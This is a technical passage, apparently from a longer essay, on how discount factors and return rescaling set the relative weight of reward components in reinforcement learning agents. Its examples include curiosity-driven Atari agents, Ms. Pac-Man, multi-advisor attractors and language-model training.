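Burda and colleagues gave their agent separate value heads for the episodic score and non-episodic curiosity, so that each could have its own discount factor. Each head helps to estimate an *advantage* for each action taken, which is how much better the action turned out than the head had predicted. Training then makes actions with a high combined advantage more likely, so the heads influence the choice of actions only indirectly. The appendix gives explicit weights of 2 for the score and 1 for curiosity.

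In Montezuma's Revenge, agents that received only curiosity rewards explored more when curiosity was non-episodic. With non-episodic curiosity, agents found more rooms with γ = 0.999 than with γ = 0.99, and one run found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

Next they combined curiosity with the score, using γ = 0.99 for both. Non-episodic curiosity again led to more rooms than episodic curiosity, but the average scores were similar. They also compared one value head with two when both rewards were episodic. They had expected two heads to help by giving the network more to learn from, but one head did slightly better. A second head adds no new way to value actions when the discount factors and stopping points are the same, but it becomes necessary when either differs.

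Raising the score's discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.999, while keeping curiosity's at 0.99, greatly improved play. Raising curiosity's γ to 0.999 as well made play worse, although the longer horizon had done no harm when curiosity was the only reward.

The final agent, which used a discount factor of γ = 0.999 for the score and 0.99 for curiosity, averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge. The same learning algorithm without curiosity averaged 2,497, and the average human score is 4,753. Both agents used γ = 0.999 for the score, so the difference between them measures the benefit of adding curiosity, not of using unequal horizons.

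The evidence on horizons is weaker, and the size of the discount effect is uncertain. Burda and colleagues explain in a footnote that the discount comparison averaged five *seeds* (training runs that differ only in their random numbers). They found a large discrepancy when they ran ten new seeds of the best setting. They suggest that a few discrete choices, such as going left or right from the first room, dominate the results in this game and produce many outliers. An earlier version of their code may also have contributed, and they advise others to compare against the later runs.

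### A weighting effect or a learning effect

Raising the score's γ gives the score more weight relative to curiosity, but it also changes what the score's value head has to learn. The table shows only the effect on weighting, for a reward 300 steps away and without the explicit weights.

| γ for the score | γ for curiosity | Play | Implied weight of the score relative to curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
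| 0.99 | 0.99 | Starting point | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | Much better | 15 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | Worse than with curiosity at 0.99 | 1 |

Play was best where the score had the most extra weight, which is consistent with a weighting effect. The curiosity-only runs also support this explanation, because γ = 0.999 did not hurt them, as it should have if long curiosity returns were simply too hard to learn. However, Burda and colleagues divide curiosity rewards by the spread of curiosity returns, which the table does not show. A higher γ increases that spread and so shrinks every curiosity reward. In the last row, curiosity may therefore have had more influence over distant outcomes but less over immediate ones.

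A learning effect could also explain the results. At γ = 0.99, a reward 300 steps away is hard to learn from, whether or not curiosity competes with it. Agents that learned Montezuma's Revenge from expert demonstrations also did best with a high discount factor. Networks with memory played worse than networks without it when the score's γ was 0.99, and better when it was 0.999. Both kinds of network used the same weights, so weighting alone can't explain the reversal, although the comparisons come from different sets of runs. Even the curiosity-only result doesn't settle the question, because both advantages feed into one policy update. Noise from long curiosity returns could obscure the score's signal but do little harm when the agent learns from curiosity alone.

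A longer score horizon seems to help mostly by improving learning, since it also helps agents that have only the score. The harm from a longer curiosity horizon more likely comes from weighting, but the evidence is limited.

To separate the two explanations of that harm, an experiment could set both discount factors to 0.999 and lower curiosity's explicit weight in stages, for example from 1 to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.03. If one of these agents played as well as the agent with a curiosity discount factor of 0.99, excess weight would be enough to explain the harm. If none did, the result would be ambiguous, because no fixed weight can reproduce a shorter horizon at every delay.

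The ambiguous case would be easier to settle with another agent that has two curiosity heads, with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.999, but lets only the 0.99 head influence the policy. If adding the 0.999 head still lowered the score, the cause would have to be learning, since that head has no weight in any decision. If the score did not fall, and the 0.999 head's predictions matched the curiosity rewards that followed, weighting would be the better explanation. Given the footnote, each setting would need at least ten seeds, all run with the same code.

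### How later Atari agents set discount factors

*Never Give Up* trains 32 policies in one network. Each adds a curiosity reward to the score, multiplied by its own explicit weight, which ranges from 0 for the policy trained only on the score to 0.3 for the most exploratory one. As this weight rises, γ falls from 0.997 to 0.99, which shortens the effective horizon from 333 steps to 100. Badia and colleagues explain that a lower γ suffices for curiosity rewards because they are frequent and vary within a small range. For the score, they want the highest possible γ because they aim to maximise the undiscounted total.

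In this design, each policy has its own γ, which applies to both of its rewards, so the horizon doesn't favor either reward within a policy. But the more exploratory policies also discount future score more heavily, which is not the case in Burda and colleagues' agent.

Agent57 keeps the 32 policies and widens the range of γ to between 0.99 and 0.9999. It also uses separate networks to estimate the values of the score and curiosity, then adds the two values. The paper proves that this is equivalent in theory to learning one value for the summed reward, but the proof assumes that both networks share the same γ. In practice, removing the separation cut performance by more than 20% on ten difficult games. Burda and colleagues had found no gain from separate values, perhaps because they added only a second head to a shared network and used a single weight for curiosity. Agent57's list of hyperparameters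 gives a γ of 0.99 for curiosity and 0.997 for the score, which doesn't match the paper's description of one γ per policy.

Before each game, Agent57 picks one of its policies based on their recent undiscounted scores. On Skiing it soon settled on a high γ, while on Hero it generally chose strong curiosity and a low γ. On four other games it started with exploratory, short-horizon policies and later moved to longer horizons. The best horizon can therefore change during training, but these choices don't isolate the effect of the horizon, because γ and the curiosity weight change together. A version of R2D2 with no curiosity reward provides a cleaner test. Letting it choose between discount factors improved its performance by nearly 20% on the ten difficult games. Because it had only one reward, the improvement can't have come from shifting weight between components.

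Pecháč and colleagues largely followed the settings of Burda and colleagues. They used γ = 0.998 for the score and 0.99 for curiosity, and kept the same explicit weights of 2 and 1. They tested three scales for the curiosity reward and found that 0.5 worked best overall, though some games did better at 0.25.

*When Should Agents Explore?* (Pîslar et al., 2021) used γ = 0.997 for both the score and the curiosity reward. In most of its experiments, the agent alternates between periods of pursuing the score and periods of pursuing curiosity, following one value head at a time instead of adding the two values. A longer horizon therefore can't give one head more weight than the other when the agent chooses an action, and the balance depends on how much time the agent spends in each mode.

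### Agents from 2025 and 2026

Separate discount factors remain unusual. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common approach that combines curiosity and task reward in one weighted sum before the agent learns any values, which leaves a single γ for both. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a novelty bonus in the style of *Never Give Up*. Its value network takes the curiosity weight as an input, so it learns values for many blends of the two rewards.

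*Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Uchibe, 2026) is a recent exception. Its robot-navigation agent learns separate values for reward and punishment, and the equations give each its own discount factor. In simulated mazes, the robot earns 5 for reaching the goal and loses 0.5 for each collision. The punishment values form a zone of low value around each obstacle, and a higher γ for punishment would widen that zone. The experiments vary how strongly the reward and punishment parts influence each other and how the agent stores its experience, so they don't show how unequal horizons would affect its behavior.

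Much reinforcement learning for language models involves no choice of horizon. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) treats a whole answer as a single action, so there is no later reward to discount. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) trains a model that calls external tools over many turns, but gives one reward for the final answer and maximises it without discounting. *ExTra* (2026) adds a novelty bonus, once per answer, for correct answers that differ from earlier ones. The balance between novelty and correctness therefore depends on explicit weights and on when the bonus is added. *ExTra* adds it after normalising the correctness rewards within a group of answers, because adding it earlier would distort the contribution of those rewards.

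*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets γ separately for each reward. It discounts the reward for a correct answer but not the reward for correct formatting, on the grounds that only correctness is needed to define the best policy. Popular training frameworks that allow discounting apply it to both rewards.

This choice gives formatting an implied weight that grows with the length of the answer. Suppose γ is 0.9999 per token (a word or part of a word). A correct answer is then worth 0.90 after 1,000 tokens and 0.37 after 10,000, while correct formatting is worth the same in both cases. Relative to correctness, formatting counts 1.1 times its explicit weight in the short answer and 2.7 times in the long one. The auxiliary reward has the longer horizon here, whereas the main task had it in the Atari agents with unequal discount factors. A designer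 who wants a fixed balance between correctness and formatting would therefore have to check it at the longest answers the model produces.

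## Deciding whether every component should have the same horizon

Designers commonly give every component the same discount factor. For example, the robot-learning method in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) has a separate value head for each reward but uses one γ for all of them. A shared γ keeps the explicit weights accurate, because no component gains influence from a longer horizon than the others. But it is not neutral, because the designer's choice of γ determines how the agent resolves conflicts between components whose rewards arrive at different times.

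### What a common discount factor guarantees

Returns that share one γ add up to the return of the summed reward. The same is true of value heads, provided that they all predict returns under the same policy π:

Σₖ wₖ Qₖ^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a), computed for the single reward Σₖ wₖ rₖ

Van Seijen and colleagues prove this for a policy that picks actions at random. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent that must reach a series of goals. The values of the goals add up to the value of the whole series, so the agent's network can evaluate one goal at a time, however long the series is.

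When components share the same γ, their explicit weights determine their relative importance at every delay. If their explicit weights are also equal, it doesn't matter which component a reward is assigned to. For example, the designer of a delivery robot could treat a damaged parcel as a delivery failure or as a safety failure without changing the total. But if delivery has a γ of 0.9 and safety has 0.99, damage 20 steps away counts for 12% of its penalty under delivery and 82% under safety, so the choice of component would change what the robot does.

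Pitis's axioms justify a fixed weighted sum when the discount factors are equal and rule it out when they are unequal. But the axioms give no reason to think that the discount factors should be equal, and Pitis notes that earlier work on combining tasks assumed equal time preference "without justification". For instance, there is no reason to assume that two partners who share a household robot are equally patient.

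### How the common value decides conflicts

Suppose the delivery robot can take a route on which it bumps into a shelf after 2 steps (a penalty of 1 for safety) and delivers a parcel after 20 steps (a reward of 3 for delivery). If it waits, it gets neither. With γ = 0.9 for both components, the bump counts for 0.81 and the parcel for 0.36, so the robot waits. With γ = 0.99 for both, the bump counts for 0.98 and the parcel for 2.45, so the robot goes. Changing the shared horizon changes the decision, even though the explicit weights stay the same.

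The switch comes where γ² = 3γ²⁰, which gives γ¹⁸ = 1/3 and γ ≈ 0.94, an effective horizon of about 17 steps. In general, a smaller reward or penalty r₁ after d₁ steps and a larger one r₂ after d₂ steps count equally when

γ = (w₁r₁ / w₂r₂)^(1/(d₂ − d₁))

With a common γ, only the difference between the delays matters. If the bump and the parcel both move 100 steps further away, the robot makes the same choice as before. But a common γ still favors components whose rewards tend to come early over those whose rewards tend to come late. A reward that arrives 18 steps later than its rival gets 15% of its rival's weight at γ = 0.9 and 83% at γ = 0.99. Lowering the common γ therefore shifts influence from components with late rewards to components with early ones, and raising it does the reverse.

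Raising the common γ also gives more weight to components with lasting effects. A permanent gain of 0.2 per step is worth 2 at γ = 0.9 and 20 at γ = 0.99, so an immediate penalty of 5 outweighs it only at the lower γ.

Designers often choose the common γ because it produces good scores, not because it reflects a considered view about how much delay should matter, so the late component can lose for a reason that the designer never endorsed. The γ that scores best also depends on the environment. In one experiment in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, which compared simple reward-collecting agents with ten different discount factors, the best γ was 0.938 when the rewards were close together and 0.969 when they were more spread out. In the robot example, the bump outweighs the parcel at 0.938 (0.88 to 0.83), but the parcel outweighs the bump at 0.969 (1.60 to 0.94). A designer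 who retuned γ for a warehouse with a different layout could therefore reverse a safety decision without noticing.

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that γ helps define what the user wants, because nothing in the environment determines it. Their example is an agent that can collect small gold nuggets nearby or larger ones further away. Which nuggets it goes for depends on γ as well as on the rewards, and the user can't see the effect of γ without training a second agent. They propose training policies for many discount factors at once and letting the user choose among the resulting behaviours. This is meant for agents with a single reward, but it would also suit an agent whose components share one γ, since only one number varies. If four components each had their own γ with ten possible values, there would be 10,000 combinations to compare.

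Removing discounting doesn't avoid the choice. In a task that ends, γ = 1 makes the parcel outweigh the bump however late it arrives, which is itself a strong assumption about delay. In an endless task, the designer could maximise the average reward per step instead, but a long-run average ignores any one-off loss. A robot that lost 1,000 in reward by destroying equipment and then earned 0.01 more per step forever would have a higher average. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), a survey of agents that learn over one uninterrupted lifetime, lists ten requirements for such agents. One is to settle how delays should affect choices, and the survey expects agents to revise the answer as conditions and priorities change.

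Changing a component's explicit weight can resolve some conflicts that seem to call for separate horizons. Suppose the designer wants the robot to avoid the bump for an ordinary parcel worth 3 that arrives after 20 steps, but to accept it for an urgent parcel worth 30 that arrives after 200 steps. With both weights at 1, the first preference requires a γ below 0.941 and the second a γ above 0.983, so no common value works. If the designer sets γ to 0.99 and triples the safety weight, the bump counts for 2.94, the ordinary parcel for 2.45 and the urgent one for 4.02, so the robot makes both choices as intended.

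### Equal horizons in Ms. Pac-Man

In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the player clears a level by eating every pellet in a maze while avoiding four ghosts. Van Seijen and colleagues built an agent for this game with their hybrid reward architecture, which gives each pellet, fruit and ghost its own value head. The agent learned close to 1,800 predictors with γ = 0.99, each for one location on one of the game's four maps. A predictor's output is between 0 and 1, and is higher the sooner Ms. Pac-Man would reach that location by moving at random.

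To get the value of an object, the agent multiplies the output of the predictor for the object's current location by an explicit weight. The weights are 10 for a pellet, 50 for a power pellet (which makes the ghosts edible for a short time), 200 for a fruit, 1,000 for an edible ghost and −1,000 for a dangerous one. The agent adds up the values and takes the action with the highest total.

The first version kept repeating the same bad route, so the researchers added random values to the total during the first 50 steps of each game. Scores climbed to about 10,000 points and then fell. The agent had trouble finishing levels because the ghost heads outweighed the pellet heads once only a few pellets remained. The problem worsened as the agent learned more about the danger from ghosts.

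The multipliers weight a ghost 100 times as heavily as a pellet, so a ghost head can cancel a single pellet head even if its action gap before multiplication is only a hundredth as large. If 50 pellets lie in the same direction, the ghost head's gap must be half as large as each pellet head's gap. The balance between eating and safety therefore shifts toward safety as the level empties, even though the discount factors and multipliers stay the same.

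To fix this, van Seijen and colleagues summed the outputs of all the point-scoring heads, rescaled the sum to between 0 and 1, and then added the ghost heads with a multiplier of −10 instead of −1,000. After rescaling, the last few pellets can have as much influence as a full maze of them. Pellets and ghosts therefore no longer have a fixed exchange rate, which is the main thing a common γ preserves.

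From the game's usual start, the final agent scored 25,304 points, compared with 15,693 for humans and 6,673 for the best earlier program. From random starting points, it scored 23,770, compared with 15,375 for humans and 2,251 for the best earlier program. The final agent also had a head that favored rarely tried actions, so rescaling doesn't account for the whole improvement. Versions without rescaling also passed 10,000 points during training if they had some form of exploration.

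The heads overstated the danger from ghosts because they estimated values for an agent that moves at random, and such an agent would often run into ghosts that a competent player can avoid. The common γ did not cause this problem either, since the heads summed to the exact value of the summed reward for that random agent. Van Seijen and colleagues did not try a shorter horizon for the ghost heads, and their results don't show whether unequal discount factors would have worked better.

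### Heads that plan as if alone

Q-learning heads are more common than heads that predict random movement, and each one plans as if only its own component mattered from the next step on. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call this *egocentric* planning. Summing such heads overstates what the agent can achieve whenever the components favor different actions, because the agent can only take one action at a time:

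Σₖ maxₐ Qₖ(s, a) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ Qₖ(s, a)

The left side uses the best action for each component separately, while the right side uses one action for all of them. Giving every component the same γ does not remove this error.

In the simplest example from Laroche and colleagues, an agent can reach goal 1 for a reward of r₁, reach goal 2 for a reward of r₂, or stay where it is. Reaching either goal ends the episode. If the agent stays, the first head predicts that it will reach goal 1 on the next step, and the second head predicts that it will reach goal 2. Staying therefore has a total value of γr₁ + γr₂, even though the agent can never collect both rewards. With r₁ = r₂ = 1 and γ = 0.9, staying is worth 1.8 and going to either goal is worth 1. The agent therefore stays, and because it faces the same choice at every step, it never reaches either goal.

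The problem also occurs when the rewards are unequal. The agent moves only if the larger reward is at least γ/(1 − γ) times the smaller one, a ratio equal to the effective horizon minus 1. This ratio is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. Adding random actions doesn't solve the problem, because the agent values staying more highly than either goal, so there is no tie to break.

Unequal horizons don't stop the agent from stalling either. If both rewards are 1, staying is worth γ₁ + γ₂, so the agent stays whenever the two discount factors add up to more than 1. With γ₁ = 0.99, γ₂ would have to be 0.01 or less for the agent to move.

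Laroche and colleagues call a state like this an *attractor*. Attractors also arise when the agent could collect every reward in turn. Suppose there are three fruits, each two steps from the agent, to the north, east and west, and a wall to the south. Walking into the wall wastes a step and is worth 3γ². Moving toward one fruit is worth γ + 2γ³, because it brings that fruit closer but takes the agent further from the other two. When γ is between 0.5 and 1, walking into the wall has the higher value (2.43 against 2.36 at γ = 0.9), so the agent keeps doing it. When γ is below 0.5, moving toward a fruit has the higher value (0.53 against 0.48 at γ = 0.4).

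Compared with a plan in which every head gets its best action immediately, walking into the wall delays all three fruits by one step, while moving delays two of them by two steps each. When γ is close to 1, each step of delay reduces a fruit's value by about the same amount, so moving is worse because its delays total four steps rather than three. When γ is low, getting one fruit without delay matters more than the extra step.

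Laroche and colleagues prove that there are no attractors if γ is at most 1/(|A| − 1), where |A| is the number of actions. The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic, that the agent can undo every move and that no reward is negative. With four directions of movement, the limit is 1/3. They relax it to 1/2 in practice, because the agent gets stuck only if some action lets it remain among the attractor states. Even at 1/2, the effective horizon is just two steps, so the agent gives little weight to rewards more than a few steps away.

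A task has no attractors at any γ if no action leaves any component worse off than wasting a turn would. Laroche and colleagues give the example of scheduling, where each component tracks progress on one job and working on another job only delays it. Navigation doesn't meet this condition, because a step toward one goal can be a step away from another.

These ideas were tested in Pac-Boy, a maze with 76 positions, about 38 fruits per game and two ghosts that move at random. The agent gets a reward of 1 for eating a fruit and −10 for touching a ghost. With egocentric heads and γ = 0.9, it went to the centre of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With γ = 0.4, it headed for nearby fruits and played almost perfectly. Shortening the common horizon from 10 steps to 1.7 was enough to stop the agent from waiting in the centre in this game, where going to the closest fruit is a good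 strategy.

A low γ also made the agent sensitive to noise. At γ = 0.4, a fruit five steps away is worth only 0.01. With random noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to each head's reward, the egocentric agent could no longer detect distant fruits reliably. It did worse than an agent with γ = 0.9 whose heads predicted the results of the agent's own policy, even when the noise for the γ = 0.9 agent had a standard deviation of 0.1.

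Laroche and colleagues call heads of this last kind *empathic*. Empathic heads work on the same principle as Russell and Zimdars's Sarsa subagents and satisfy the shared-policy condition. *Agnostic* heads satisfy it too, but the policy they share is the random one used in Ms. Pac-Man. The table compares the three kinds when all heads have the same γ.

| Kind of head | Assumption about later actions | Sum of the heads | Play in Pac-Boy |
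|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | Best for this component alone | Too high when components disagree | Stalls at γ = 0.9, near-optimal at 0.4 |
| Agnostic | Random | Exact for random behaviour | Rarely eats all the fruits at γ = 0.9 |
| Empathic | Chosen by the aggregator | Exact if every head observes the full state | Near-optimal at γ = 0.9 |

Empathic heads are no longer guaranteed to converge when each head observes only part of the state. A head that observes just one fruit doesn't have enough information to predict exactly what the aggregator will do about the others, so it has to rely on an estimate. Learning still converged in all of Laroche and colleagues' experiments, but they have no proof that it always will.

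Egocentric heads remain attractive because they are easy to learn. The egocentric value of a fruit depends only on its distance, while its true value depends on the best route through all the fruits. Laroche and colleagues trained networks to predict both from 1,000 examples on a small grid. Perfectly learned true values would have led to much better play, but the egocentric values were easier to learn. Performance with egocentric values tended to fall sharply as γ approached 1, because of attractors. A designer who uses egocentric heads should therefore check for stalls after lengthening the horizons, whether or not the horizons are equal.

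### When a common discount factor is appropriate

Using the same γ for every component is easiest to justify when the components are parts of one objective in the same units, such as points in a game. The designer then needs to make only one decision about how much to discount delayed rewards, and splitting the reward is just a way to make learning easier.

A shared horizon is also reasonable when the components are alike. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) simulates an animal with four bodily needs, each served by a different resource. The needs start at the same level, have the same target and run down at the same rate, and the resources lie in patches of the same shape. Each need has its own Q-learning module with γ = 0.5, and the agent acts on the sum of the module values. Because the needs are so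 similar, a common γ gives no obvious advantage to any of them. Real needs are less alike. For example, an animal can go much longer without food than without water, so the consequences of neglecting them arrive at different times.

Dulberg and colleagues chose 0.5 because it worked best of the discount factors they tried on a single network that handled all four needs, and they gave the modules the same setting. This makes the comparison between the two designs fair, but it doesn't show that 0.5 is the best shared value for the modules or the best value for each one. It may also have helped the modules in a way that the researchers didn't discuss. The modules are egocentric and the agent has four movements, so 0.5 equals the relaxed limit of Laroche and colleagues. The limit gives no guarantee here, because rewards can be negative, but a much higher γ might have made the agent stall between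 resources. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, a follow-up, reports that the modular design greatly improved an agent's ability to satisfy its needs.

The case for separate discount factors is stronger when a single discount factor, γ, can't serve two rewards well. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for repetition. They penalized repetition because the model had begun repeating itself on hard problems to make its answers longer. They gave each reward its own γ and tried different combinations. A low γ made the repetition penalty more effective because the penalty then fell mainly on the repeated words rather than on everything written before them. The reward for a correct answer needed a high γ because it arrives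 at the end and has to reach the early steps of the reasoning. When its γ was too low, the model abandoned approaches that did not quickly lead to an answer, and its performance fell.

In this experiment, γ mainly determined which words received credit or blame during training. Any shared value would have either spread the blame for repetition too widely or cut off the credit for early reasoning. This is a good reason to use separate discount factors, but they still affect how heavily each component is weighted.

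When the concern is what the agent should prefer rather than how well it learns, the designer can ask whether its choice between two outcomes should change if both are delayed by the same number of steps. If a robot refuses to risk a bump in 2 steps for a parcel in 20, the designer might reasonably expect it to refuse the same trade when both are 100 steps further away. A common γ with suitable explicit weights can express that preference. If the choice should change with distance, a fixed weighted sum needs unequal discount factors, and the robot may then reverse its decision as the bump gets closer.

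## Rescaling returns when horizons differ

A designer with good reasons to use unequal discount factors may still want to reduce the influence that a long horizon gives a component. The usual way is to rescale the components' returns. No fixed factor can cancel a difference in horizons for every decision, so each scheme keeps one comparison unchanged and shifts the others. Some schemes don't change the agent's preferences and only make the values easier to learn.

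The examples again use the animal with two drives. Drive A earns a reward of 1 per step of food, with γ = 0.9, and drive B earns 0.2 per step of safety, with γ = 0.99.

### Multiplying by 1 − γ

Multiplying a return by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average of future rewards. The weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so a steady reward of r per step has a rescaled value of r at any horizon. Rescaling both drives' returns has the same effect as giving B an explicit weight of 0.1. A then outweighs B by 5 to 1 in permanent choices and by 50 to 1 in choices about the current step, and the crossover delay rises from 17 steps to 42.

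B loses influence over the current step because a longer horizon spreads the same total weight over more steps. A puts 10% of its weight on the current step and B only 1%. An immediate collision would need a penalty of more than 10 to outweigh a single step of food. This weighting may be acceptable if the safety component is meant to prevent lasting damage, but not if it is meant to prevent the next collision.

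*Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019) applies the same correction in reverse, enlarging the reward with the smaller total instead of shrinking the one with the larger total. Its agents receive a curiosity reward at every step and a task reward that is either 0 or 1. The method divides curiosity by its running standard deviation, takes the average r̄ of the result, and multiplies the task reward by 3r̄/(1 − γ), where γ is curiosity's discount factor. With r̄ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, reaching the goal gives a reward of 150, three times the discounted total of an endless stream of average curiosity rewards. If the task's discount factor is also 0.99, the discounted task reward equals that total when the goal is about 109 steps away. The factor of 3 came from a search over 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, so the balance still depended on tuning.

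### Dividing by the spread of returns

Another common scheme divides a component's rewards by the standard deviation of its returns. If the rewards contain independent noise at each step with standard deviation σ, the returns have a standard deviation of σ/√(1 − γ²). This is 2.3σ for A and 7.1σ for B, so the division cuts B relative to A by a factor of 3.1 instead of 10. The factor is smaller because independent noise partly cancels when summed over a long horizon, while a steady reward does not. A now wins the permanent choice by only 1.5 to 1, and the crossover delay is 29 steps.

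This result assumes that both rewards are equally noisy. If the noise is proportional to the reward, B's noise is a fifth of A's, and the same procedure increases B's weight relative to A's by 60%. B is then favored 3.2 to 1 in the permanent choice, and the crossover delay falls to 12 steps. Dividing by the spread cancels the units of a component's rewards, so if a designer made food rewards large because food matters, that emphasis is lost and the designer has to restore it with an explicit weight.

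Persistent noise brings the correction closer to 1 − γ. If each reward has a correlation of ρ with the next one, ρ² with the one after that, and so on, the correlation multiplies the variance of the return by (1 + γρ)/(1 − γρ). With equal noise in both drives, B is cut by a factor of 4.2 at ρ = 0.9 and 7.4 at ρ = 0.99, and the factor approaches 10 as ρ approaches 1. The size of the correction therefore depends on the environment as well as on the discount factors.

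The table compares the schemes for the two drives. Rescaling by reward range assumes that each drive's reward varies between zero and its full amount.

| Scheme | Weight of B relative to A | A to B, current step only | A to B, permanent choice | Crossover delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 1 | 5 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 17 |
| Multiply by 1 − γ | 0.1 | 50 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 42 |
| Divide by return spread, equal independent noise | 0.32 | 15 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 29 |
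| Divide by return spread, noise proportional to reward | 1.6 | 3.1 to 1 | 1 to 3.2 | 12 |
| Divide by reward range | 5 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 10 | 0 |
| Rescale learning errors only | 1 | 5 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 17 |

Dividing by the range of the rewards doesn't account for γ, so the long horizon keeps its tenfold advantage in permanent choices. This can still be the best scheme for learning. *RLeXplore* (2024) compared min-max rescaling, division by a running standard deviation and no rescaling for several kinds of curiosity reward. Agents with unscaled rewards failed to explore in every environment tested, and min-max rescaling was the more robust option in Super Mario Bros. These results are about exploration and don't show which scheme gives a sensible balance between curiosity and another component.

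### Which discount factor sets the scale

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) divides curiosity rewards by a running estimate of the standard deviation of their discounted sum, so that the value function can learn quickly while the rewards change. Curiosity is the agent's only reward, so the division does not change which behaviour is best. Random network distillation divides curiosity rewards in the same way, but its agent also pursues the game score, so the division affects how much curiosity counts relative to the score. It clips each score reward to between −1 and 1 instead of rescaling it this way. Its weights therefore give 2 to each clipped game point and 1 to each standard deviation of curiosity return.

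The random network distillation paper does not state which discount factor goes into the estimate. A bug report for CleanRL, a library of reinforcement learning implementations, quotes the original code, which keeps a running sum of curiosity rewards. At each time step, the code multiplies the old sum by a fixed factor below 1 and adds the new reward. In a 2018 discussion of OpenAI's Baselines code, reproduced by Lightrun, a contributor explains that this factor should equal the γ that the agent uses to compute advantages. By that convention, the factor for curiosity in random network distillation would be 0.99.

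The normaliser's γ matters when a designer changes the horizon. Raising curiosity's γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the spread of its returns 3.2 times as large if the noise is independent. If the normaliser also uses the new γ, an immediate curiosity reward counts about a third as much as before, and a permanent stream counts 3.2 times as much. If the normaliser stays at 0.99, the immediate reward counts the same as before and the permanent stream counts ten times as much. It is easy to leave the normaliser's γ unchanged by mistake in Gymnasium, a standard library of environments, because its reward normaliser has its own γ setting. That normaliser also keeps a single scale for the whole reward, so an agent with several components needs a separate normaliser for each.

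CleanRL's version added up rewards across parallel copies of the game instead of across time. The user who found the bug thought it made little difference, because normalisation needs only an approximate scale. This is reasonable for learning speed, but an estimate off by a factor of two also changes curiosity's weight by a factor of two.

These normalisers divide by the standard deviation but don't subtract the mean. The Baselines contributor explains that an agent has a reason to stay alive if it receives 1 at every step, but not if it receives 0. In a task that can end, subtracting the mean from a component's rewards would therefore change the agent's preferences, even if the designer had set the scale carefully.

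*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* also rescales the advantages in each training batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an agent with several value components sums their advantages first, the rescaling multiplies them all by the same factor and doesn't change their balance. If it rescales each component's advantages before summing, every component has the same typical influence on training, regardless of its horizon. Rescaling each component separately comes closest to equalising the action gaps, but a component that the agent's choice of action seldom affects then counts as much as one it affects at every step.

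### Rescaling errors instead of values

Unequal horizons also cause a learning problem, which can be solved without changing the agent's preferences. When a network has several value heads, training adjusts the shared layers to reduce all the heads' errors at once. Heads with long horizons tend to predict larger numbers and make larger errors, so they can dominate those adjustments.

The one-step error of a head is δ = r + γV′ − V, where V is its prediction for the current state and V′ is its prediction for the next one. Dividing δ by a constant changes how much the head's errors affect the network's weights, but the average error is still zero at the same predictions. B's head still learns a value of 20 for staying in the burrow forever, and the crossover delay stays at 17 steps. Dividing the head's output by ten instead would reduce that value to 2 and change the animal's choice.

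Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, divide each head's errors by σ, where

σ² = V[R] + V[γ] E[G²]

Here V[R] is the variance of the rewards, V[γ] is the variance of the discount factor and E[G²] is the average squared return. The discount factor varies because it drops to zero at the last step of an episode. If it is otherwise constant and episodes last T steps, V[γ] is about γ²/T. A longer horizon increases σ mainly by increasing the returns.

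Schaul and colleagues derive the formula by estimating the variance of δ early in learning, when errors reflect the problem rather than the learner's progress, and by treating the parts of δ as independent. They drop the term (1 − γ)²V[G] because it is much smaller than the reward variance, V[R]. Under their approximation V[G] ≈ V[R]/(1 − γ), the term equals (1 − γ)V[R], which is 1% of the reward variance at γ = 0.99.

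In an endless task with bounded returns, V[γ] is zero, so σ² reduces to V[R], which doesn't depend on γ. Using σ to weight the components in such a task would correct for the variability of the rewards but not for B's horizon advantage.

Schaul and colleagues also explain why simpler scales fall short for learning. Dividing by the effective horizon is often too conservative, because the largest possible error grows with the horizon but the typical error is much smaller. Dividing by the standard deviation of returns ignores their order. A smooth sequence of returns and a shuffled copy have the same standard deviation, but the sudden jumps in the shuffled copy are harder to learn. Neither point counts against multiplying by 1 − γ to express a preference.

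The main experiment used one network with ten value heads on 57 Atari games. The heads combined five discount factors (0, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 1) with two versions of the score, clipped and unclipped. Without rescaling, the heads' training losses typically varied about a hundredfold across discount factors, and the agent did hardly better with ten heads than with one. With return-based scaling, the ten-headed agent did much better, and all its heads became more accurate, especially those with low discount factors.

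The agent chose one head to follow for each game and never added the heads' values, so a shift of weight between summed components can't explain the improvement. Scaling made no meaningful difference to an agent with a single head. Schaul and colleagues attribute this mainly to the Adam optimiser, which already rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients. Adam can't balance several heads that share parameters, because it receives only their combined gradient. They ran each game with one seed, but the result holds across the whole set of games.

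In practice, rescaling errors can change an agent's choices even when the designer hasn't changed how the value components are weighted. A network of limited size can't make every head accurate, so changing how much each head's error counts in training changes which predictions are wrong, and the agent uses those predictions to choose.

### Pop-Art

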